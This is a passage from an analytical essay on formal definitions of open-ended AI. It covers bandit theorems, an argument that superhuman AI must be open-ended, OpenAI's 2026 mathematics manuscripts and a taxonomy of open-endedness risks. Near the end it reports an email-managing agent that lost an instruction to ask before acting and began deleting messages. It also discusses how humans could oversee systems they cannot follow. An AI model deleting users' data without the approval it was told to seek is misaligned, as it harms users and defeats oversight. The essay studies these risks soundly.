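| Linear, with $d$ unknown numbers and Gaussian noise | proportional to $d \log T$ |
| Gaussian process, under standard assumptions | grows more slowly than $T$ |
| Infinitely many independent arms | $\log T$ |

With 1,000 arms, identifying which one to pull takes at most $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, even if the agent gathers infinitely much information. If a machine always pays the same amount, some number between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals infinitely many decimal places, but almost none of them help the agent choose. *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making* similarly reports, for a bandit with one best arm, that information and the chance of success need not rise together.

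The limit also separates this definition from continual learning as defined in Abel and Precup's *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A continual learner might switch forever among five policies, but if those policies are the arms of a bandit, the bit-equivalent never exceeds $\log 5$, or about 1.6 nats.

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of $d$ numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. As the agent's estimates of the weights improve, each noisy observation adds less information. Gaussian-process bandits allow a continuous range of actions, and similar actions usually have similar rewards. These bandits have infinitely many unknowns, but a finite number of them account for nearly all the variation, so the total information again grows more slowly than $T$.

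With infinitely many arms whose average payouts are independent and follow the same distribution, all arms look alike until the agent tries them. After $T$ rounds it has tried at most $T$ arms, so it can usefully choose only among those. A choice among $T$ arms carries at most $\ln T$ nats of information, which is only 13.8 nats after a million rounds.

This last case shows how demanding the linear condition is. Suppose each arm has a fixed payout drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 1,000 arms pays about 3.2 on average, the best of a million pays about 4.9, and this average rises without limit as the number of arms grows. Learning never ends here either, but it slows down. A curve that rises logarithmically would pass Sigaud and colleagues' practical test, but Zhu and Van Roy require useful information to keep arriving at a steady rate.

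### The insatiable bandit

They call the environment that passes their test the "insatiable linear bandit". It can be pictured as an endless list of items. In each round the agent includes any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. The values are independent of one another, and each follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1:

$$\bar r_\theta(a) = \sum_i a_i\theta_i, \qquad a_i \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \theta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(-1,1).$$

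An unfamiliar item loses 1 on average, but about 16% of items have a positive value, and the agent can include a good item in every later round. Without noise, a simple agent could try one new item per round and keep the good ones. After $t$ rounds its expected reward would be about $0.083t - 1$, or 82 after 1,000 rounds.

Zhu and Van Roy also have to show that the agent can't earn such rewards without information. If an action includes $x$ items on average and carries $I$ nats, its expected reward is at most $-x + \sqrt{2Ix}$. The first term is the average loss from including items blindly, and the second is the most that the information can add. The whole expression is largest at $x = I/2$, where it equals $I/2$. Therefore

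$$B_\rho \ge 2\rho.$$

Each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, so an agent whose reward grows in proportion to time satisfies the definition. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can exceed this linear rate, because the expected reward after $t$ rounds is at most $t$.

Without a minimum of this kind, the definition can lead to odd results. The secret-number game of Arumugam and colleagues seems to be an example, though neither paper includes this calculation. In the version with doubling payments, each number in the sequence contains about 2.25 nats of information. A student has to know seven numbers, or about 15.7 nats, to earn at least 100 dollars in every round.

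But the bit-equivalent depends on averages. A student who somehow knows the first 20 numbers in one round out of every 10,000, and recites nothing in the others, earns about 106 dollars per round on average, while the actions carry only 0.0045 nats of information. Longer sequences and rarer rounds reduce this information further, so the bit-equivalent of every reward is zero. The game isn't open-ended by the 2026 definition, although a student who stops exploring does worse than they could.

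### A reward of 10

The next example uses the method of one of Zhu and Van Roy's proofs, but is not in their paper. Suppose somebody tells the agent which of the first $m$ items in the insatiable bandit have positive values, and the agent includes exactly those. How large must $m$ be for an expected reward of 10?

Let $\phi$ and $\Phi$ be the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each item adds

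$$\eta = \mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_i, 0)] = \phi(1) - \Phi(-1) \approx 0.2420 - 0.1587 = 0.0833$$

to the expected reward. The agent includes an item with probability 0.1587, so the decision to include or skip it carries

$$h = -0.1587\log 0.1587 - 0.8413\log 0.8413 \approx 0.437 \text{ nats}.$$

With 120 items the expected reward is 9.998, just short of 10, so the agent needs 121. The decisions about these items carry $121 \times 0.4374 \approx 52.9$ nats, so the bit-equivalent of 10 is at most 52.9 nats. The general bound implies that it is at least 20 nats.

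The rule is wasteful because it treats an item worth 0.01 like an item worth 2. If the agent includes only items worth more than 1.5, it needs a list of 884 items but only about 33 nats. A random rule needs even fewer nats. Under this rule, the agent includes an item worth $\theta_i$ with probability $p\,e^{2\theta_i}$, or with certainty if that number exceeds 1. When $p$ is very small, the included items are worth about 1 each on average, and each inclusion takes about 2 nats. A reward of 10 then takes about 20 nats spread over roughly $10/p$ items. The total approaches 20 nats as $p$ shrinks, so the bit-equivalent of 10 is exactly 20 nats.

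### Learning a growing part of the list

Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, fails in this environment. In each round it draws a random guess at $\theta$ from the current posterior distribution, then takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. This normally makes it try uncertain actions often enough to learn about them. But here infinitely many items are untried. The guess is positive for about 16% of them, so the best action would include infinitely many items, which the rules don't allow.

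Restricting the algorithm to the first 1,000 items gives it a valid action, but it starts by including about 159 unknown items worth −1 each on average, for an expected reward of −159. A longer list makes this initial loss larger. A fixed list also limits what the algorithm can achieve later, because the average bit-equivalent can't exceed $M\log 2$ with $M$ items.

Zhu and Van Roy therefore let the list grow. Their proof divides play into periods that double in length, lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In each period, the algorithm considers a number of items equal to a small fraction $\alpha$ of the period's length, with a minimum of one. It has time to learn about these before the list gets longer, and its total reward grows with the square of the time. The proof's constants are very conservative, requiring $\alpha$ to be below about 0.000054, or one item for every 18,000 rounds. The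 theorem concerns how fast the reward eventually grows, so it doesn't show how quickly a practical program could lengthen its list.

Zhu and Van Roy distinguish an agent's objective from its "learning target", the part of the environment the agent is trying to learn about. The learning target grows from the first item to the first hundred and then the first thousand, while the rule for calculating reward stays the same.

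### Why a fixed objective need not end learning

In the insatiable bandit, the agent has an explicit objective that never changes, which is to maximise the sum of the values of the items it includes. The environment is still open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition, so an environment can be open-ended even when the objective is fixed. The secret-number game supports the same conclusion without the bit-equivalent, because its payment rule is also fixed and no student does best by stopping exploration.

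AlphaGo also had a fixed objective, but perfect play would end its progress. The insatiable bandit has no best action, because adding another good item always improves the total. Its reward is a selection criterion and a standard of judgement, but there is no goal state.

The rewards don't have to be unlimited either. In another version, Zhu and Van Roy pass the sum through the logistic function $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. They prove that

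$$B_\rho \ge 2\log\frac{1}{1-\rho} - 2\log 2.$$

An expected reward of 0.99 requires at least 7.8 nats, and 0.9999 requires at least 17.0. The required number of nats grows without limit as the reward approaches 1, so this environment also satisfies the definition. But the environment resembles Sigaud and colleagues' example of target speeds that approach a maximum. An observer who ignores differences of 0.01 or less would see no improvement after 0.99, even if the agent kept learning.

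These results count against the general claim in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) that performance within a fixed purpose reaches a ceiling set by its domain, and that open-ended intelligence has to create new purposes. The linear version has no ceiling, and in the logistic version the agent keeps learning but never reaches the ceiling. The claim is more plausible when the domain contains only a finite amount to learn.

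The insatiable bandit avoids that condition because it contains infinitely many unknown values, but a computer simulation of it might not. Suppose a program generates all the values from a 64-bit seed, and the designer knows the program but not the seed. No action can carry more than $64\log 2$ (about 44) nats of information about the values. The bit-equivalent stays below that limit, so the simulated environment isn't open-ended for this designer. Deterministic programs posed the same problem for the ideal observer.

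The theorems also leave a practical problem unsolved. Hughes and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective effectively while keeping it open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy have shown that a system can be both directed and open-ended in an environment they built for the purpose.

### What somebody still has to choose

A defender of the observer-relative definitions can reply that the reward now has the role of the observer's loss, because somebody has to decide what to reward. The simple agent that tries one item per round shows how much this choice matters. Its actions form a growing record of decisions to keep or drop an item. To an observer who knows only the distribution of values, each decision is an independent random event. An observer who predicts the agent's choices further ahead faces about 0.44 nats of extra uncertainty per item, and seeing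 more recent choices removes some of it.

Like the random walk discussed earlier, the agent's growing list meets the 2024 conditions even with a minimum gap, but fails if the observer subtracts the noise. The important difference is that the agent's choices earn reward. If the items had no value, the list would be as dull as the walk.

The definition also depends on the designer's initial beliefs, because mutual information measures how much an action reveals beyond them. A designer who already knew the value of every item would have nothing to learn, so the bit-equivalent would be zero. The same bandit is therefore open-ended for one designer but not for another, much as AlphaGo is open-ended for a professional but not for an oracle.

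Someone also has to choose the possible actions. *TerraLingua* objects that most definitions require researchers to specify the relevant entities and dimensions in advance, although open-ended systems produce novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. The insatiable bandit clearly has this problem, since it selects every action from the same list. Banzhaf and colleagues would call the results variation. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that whether a problem calls for continual learning depends on the policies and the learning rule that the designer allows.

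Some activities, such as the unforeseeable tasks that Sigaud and colleagues had in mind, may have no suitable reward to choose. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) calls for a theory of what keeps discovery going when objectives drift or no fixed objective is adequate. Zhu and Van Roy's theorems assume a reward, so they don't address such cases.

The definition is also limited to bandits, where actions have no lasting effect on the environment. It doesn't yet cover chess, or a robot that can knock over the blocks it is stacking. Zhu and Van Roy say the next step is to address environments with states that change over time. They also admit that a designer has to supply the sequence of learning targets, which may make their algorithm fragile in practice.

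### The reward as a target

The reward rule is fixed before the agent starts, so the critics' description fits exactly on this question. Unlike an external observer's standard, the rule also steers the agent, which has no other measure of success.

The set of actions limits what can appear more than the reward does. An agent in the insatiable bandit can only include or skip items, but it never runs out of items to try. Including bad items lowers its reward, but it can still include them.

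Whoever chooses the reward sets the standard. Zhu and Van Roy chose the reward in their example because they could prove theorems about it, and the items on the list don't have to be things anyone wants.

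## Whose standards count when the system is superhuman

Zhu and Van Roy let the designer reward anything, but Hughes and colleagues need a standard that matters to people because they use their definition to support a claim about the future of AI. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, they argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), which they define as a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. Whether they are right depends on who has to find the system's output novel and learnable, and their choice of observer changes during the argument.

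### The argument and its observers

The argument has four steps:

1. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
2. An ASI can do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
3. An ASI must therefore be open-ended as well.
4. Training on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to make a system open-ended, so builders should combine foundation models with methods designed for endless discovery.

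The observer in the claim about human invention is humanity as a whole. Hughes and colleagues write that human technology stays open-ended to people because people compress what they know into a form that collective memory can hold.

The description of an ASI doesn't refer to an observer. It only compares the system's performance with that of individual people. A program could beat every living mathematician on any single problem and still fall short of what mathematicians have built together over centuries. To conclude that an ASI must be open-ended, we have to assume that open-ended invention is among the tasks it does better than people. Even then, the 2024 definition classifies a system by what it produces, so an ASI that could invent things forever but spent all its time routing parcels would not count as open-ended.

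The argument's conclusion is about a human observer. The abstract says that the ingredients are in place for open-endedness "with respect to a human observer", and that "such open-endedness" is essential to any ASI. The claim that an ASI's output would be novel to humans is plausible, since people would probably struggle to predict inventions that no human could have made. But no step in the argument supports the claim that humans could learn from that output. Greater ability may even make this less likely, because AlphaZero's policies stopped being learnable to average players once the program was far enough ahead of them.

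### The 2024 forecast about data

The last step rests partly on a 2024 forecast by Hughes and colleagues that foundation models would soon stop improving much if developers only scaled up training on passive data, meaning data collected in advance. They accepted that someone could list in hindsight everything an artificial superintelligence had learned from, but doubted that anyone could efficiently collect it all beforehand, because people seldom keep a full record of how ideas develop.

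AI systems have kept improving quickly since then, at least in mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei attributes the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models took about three years to pass 90% on a 2021 test of school arithmetic, but passed 90% on a 2025 competition paper as soon as it appeared. By October 2026, OpenAI's models had outgrown its existing mathematics tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

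So anyone who took the forecast to mean that AI would stall was wrong. But the forecast was only about passive data, and developers added other methods, so we can't tell how far passive data alone would have taken them. One of those methods, reinforcement learning, was among the four routes that Hughes and colleagues had recommended. Its success doesn't show that open-endedness was what had been missing, since reinforcement learning also works with a fixed objective and a fixed set of problems.

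### A superintelligence that people can't follow

Suppose the observer is human. Hughes and colleagues say that a system whose artifacts become too complex for people to understand "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". Such a system could still outperform people at everything. It would then be an ASI that isn't open-ended, so the claim that every ASI is open-ended would be false.

A defender can read the claim as one about which superintelligence we should want. Much of the paper supports this reading. It describes solving the safety problems, including the problem of human understanding, as part of the "minimum specifications" for an open-ended system worth building. This is reasonable because a system that nobody can learn from is hard to oversee and use. But it makes open-endedness a requirement for an ASI worth building, not for every ASI, since a careless company could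 still build one that nobody understands. On this reading, the reasons for wanting oversight support the claim, and the argument from human invention adds little.

A defender could also point out that learnability requires better predictions, not full understanding. A dog gets better at predicting its owner without understanding the owner's job, and people might likewise keep getting better at predicting an ASI they could never explain. This could satisfy the formula, but it would not provide the informed oversight for which Hughes and colleagues wanted human observers.

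An ASI may well be finitely open-ended for people, who might learn from it for ten years and then no longer be able to. But AdA was already finitely open-ended for about a month, so this property doesn't distinguish an ASI from much weaker systems.

### A system that judges itself

The definition also allows a system to be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a person who has a series of sudden insights, each surprising and helpful for the next. They expect that an ASI, with more memory than people, might still judge itself open-ended after people no longer do.

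If the system itself is the observer, the claim about ASI becomes easier to believe. A system that extends its own knowledge would probably surprise itself and learn from the surprise. But the standard would be its own, and footnote 2 requires the loss to be chosen without any knowledge of the system, which a system choosing its own loss can hardly do. Its designers can follow this rule by choosing the loss before they build the system, but the standard is then theirs.

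The system's verdict on itself need not be arbitrary, though. Even if outsiders couldn't follow its work, they could record its predictions about its own later work and check whether the predictions improve. This check could expose a false claim of open-endedness. It wouldn't show whether the work was worth anything, because a system that only tracked a random walk could also pass.

Hughes and colleagues say that human observers must be "pre-eminent for the purposes of safety", because an ASI might disagree with humans about when its open-endedness has ended.

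### How much people can be taught

The two verdicts might never differ if the system could teach people well enough. Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. They suggest building systems whose goal is to teach, and using AI to explain what happens inside other AI systems. They admit that the explanations would have to keep up as the system grows more complex.

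If that works, the claim still holds with people as the observers, but it depends on how much and how quickly people can learn. Go and chess players learned from programs that far outplayed them. People can also specialise and rely on one another's expertise, so nobody has to learn everything. But an ASI could produce results much faster than people can study them, and in subjects where people's existing concepts help less than they do in chess.

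### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics now offers a case of this kind. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third had one when OpenAI announced them.

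People quickly found errors in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a wrong sign in one also invalidated two that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites New Scientist. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but warns that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

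A formal proof doesn't always verify the written proof published with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a computer-checked proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Even so, a mathematician who studied the paper would not have studied the proof that the computer checked.

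Marro and colleagues propose a way for people to help check answers they can't fully understand. AI models look for specific errors, and people settle only the narrow disputes that result. For example, a person could confirm that a sign is wrong without following everything around it. But they acknowledge that surviving this criticism doesn't show that an answer is correct.

### Checking without learning

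People can check a proof without learning anything that helps with the next one. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that one of OpenAI's October proofs simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work, but that he doubts anyone understands it yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) identifies the result as a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, and adds that nobody had yet verified the proof. Kim could therefore use the theorem without fully trusting it or being able to explain it.

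Other mathematicians had similar trouble with the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop", and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, as Infobae reports. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

There are some signs of learning. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that a disproof its model found in May has already inspired further work, though the company has an interest in saying so. Two months is also a short time to judge the October papers, since mathematicians often need months or years to absorb a major proof.

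Under the 2024 definition, whether a series of computer-checked proofs counts as novel depends on what the loss scores. If it scores only whether each proof passes the check, a run of correct proofs soon becomes perfectly predictable, and the series is no longer novel. But knowing that a computer has accepted one proof barely helps an observer predict the ideas in the next, if those ideas are what the loss scores.

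Experimenters could measure the learning directly by having number theorists study half of the result families, then predict which methods the model used in the other half. A control group would predict those methods without studying the first half. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Speed would still be a problem even if every proof were teachable. If one expert needed a month to understand each of the 372 families, understanding them all would take that person 31 years. If companies published that many families every month, 372 experts would have to read full-time to keep up. The mathematical community is large enough for that, but its members might prefer to do other work.

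The papers alone don't show that the model is open-ended, no matter who judges them. OpenAI told Scientific American that almost every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If the model didn't change between problems and the problems came in no particular order, the papers fail the novelty condition, as uniform noise does.

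Mathematics done by people and successive AI models is a better candidate. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Vedomosti reports that experts are still assessing the proof, while 72news.ru says researchers have verified it. Alpöge remarked that answers now often arrive before explanations.

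### Which people?

Human observers won't all reach the same verdict. Hughes and colleagues say their definition "gracefully encompasses" the different perspectives of individuals and of groups such as companies and governments, but they don't say how to combine the verdicts.

Voting doesn't settle whose standards count. Suppose three people follow the same series of papers. A newcomer is often surprised but learns nothing. A researcher is surprised and learns. A specialist still learns a little from each paper, but the papers no longer become harder for them to predict.

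| Observer | Novel? | Learnable? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two conditions separately, both pass by two votes to one, so the series is open-ended. If they vote on open-endedness itself, it fails by two votes to one. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also arise when several judges decide a case.

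A group can also know things that none of its members knows. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood, yet mathematicians had relied on the theorem for years. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math used AI to put the whole proof into Lean in November 2026, and that the company says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. The community could learn from a body of work that was too large for any individual, so an ASI might remain open-ended to a profession even after none of its members could follow it alone.

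Companies and governments differ from other observers in what they can see and what they care about. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, but the company has given the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. OpenAI also knows which problems its model failed to solve, and Sutherland wants it to publish those as well. The formula assumes that the observer sees the artifacts as they appear, but outsiders see only those the company selects. A government might see even less and ask only whether a new result threatens its codes.

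Hughes and colleagues could answer that we can report the verdicts side by side without combining them. That is enough for describing a system, but if a rule says a company must stop a system once people can no longer learn from it, somebody has to decide whose learning counts. For such a rule, the people responsible for overseeing the system seem a better choice than the average person, but the definition doesn't specify them.

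### Risks derived from the definition

Sheth and colleagues use the definition differently, to describe risks relative to what an observer knows, though they note that it "introduces subjectivity".

Let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm done by a future artifact, and let $M_t$ stand for everything the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\big],$$

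and an artifact is acceptably safe if this number is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. They say that safety certification fails if one artifact is acceptable but a later one is not:

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

This formula doesn't quite capture their worry, because it makes both estimates with the knowledge available at time $t$. Suppose the threshold is 1. A laboratory that expects a harm of 0.2 from next month's results and 3 from next year's meets the condition for failure, although it foresaw the danger. A laboratory that expects 0.2 from both doesn't meet the condition, even if next year's results turn out to cause a harm of 50. A closer match would be an artifact that seemed acceptable at first but not after the observer had learned more by a later time $s$:

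$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \le \epsilon < R_s(A_{t^*}), \qquad t < s < t^*.$$

Sheth and colleagues list seven risks. Besides unpredictability, they expect that designers will have to give up some control to get creativity, that a system's values may drift, and that people will find it hard to trace how a result came about. The system may also waste resources or harm society. Finally, they claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse.

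Their examples come from existing agents that are not yet fully open-ended. In one, an agent managing an email inbox ran short of working memory, lost an instruction to ask before acting, and began deleting messages. The failure was serious, but it was caused by forgetting, not novelty. For the triangle, they cite a registry of add-ons for such agents that grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days and had 512 vulnerabilities. This suggests that safety fell behind growth in one case, but it doesn't show that it always must.

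Sheth and colleagues describe open-ended AI as producing artifacts that are novel and learnable "to humans". Under this definition, a system that became too advanced for humans to understand would stop being open-ended just when people found it hardest to oversee. Sheth and colleagues reduce the problem by saying that many of the risks also apply to systems that only partly meet the definition.

One of their proposals, that designers set a "complexity budget", bears directly on learnability. The budget would limit how much the system's artifacts may change from one to the next, so that people have time to follow. They also suggest AI overseers that develop alongside the main system and might be open-ended themselves. Somebody would then have to oversee those AIs, and would need a standard for judging them.

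Some people object that so much caution could slow useful science. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want researchers to study the risks before anyone deploys such systems, and don't want broad limits on development.

### The human standard as a target

If people are the observers, the 2024 definition fixes their loss in advance, but the system may change what they care about. Sheth and colleagues warn that people's preferences could adapt to what machines produce. Under the definition, the observer can't intervene on the system, but the system can still influence the observer, because learning from a system changes the observer.

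A human who only observes an ASI from outside doesn't steer it. But if its builders train it to teach people, or use a proxy observer to predict what people will learn from, human learning becomes a selection criterion. The fixed-objective objection then applies to the kind of ASI that Hughes and colleagues recommend.

A system can produce results that people can't follow. A complexity budget would prevent this, and so would a builder who rejected every result that people couldn't learn from. Either limit would keep the system open-ended to people, but would also rule out discoveries that nobody can yet understand.

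Mathematicians judged OpenAI's manuscripts only after the company had applied its own standard. It published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also posed some of the problems, because they seem too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, Infobae reports.
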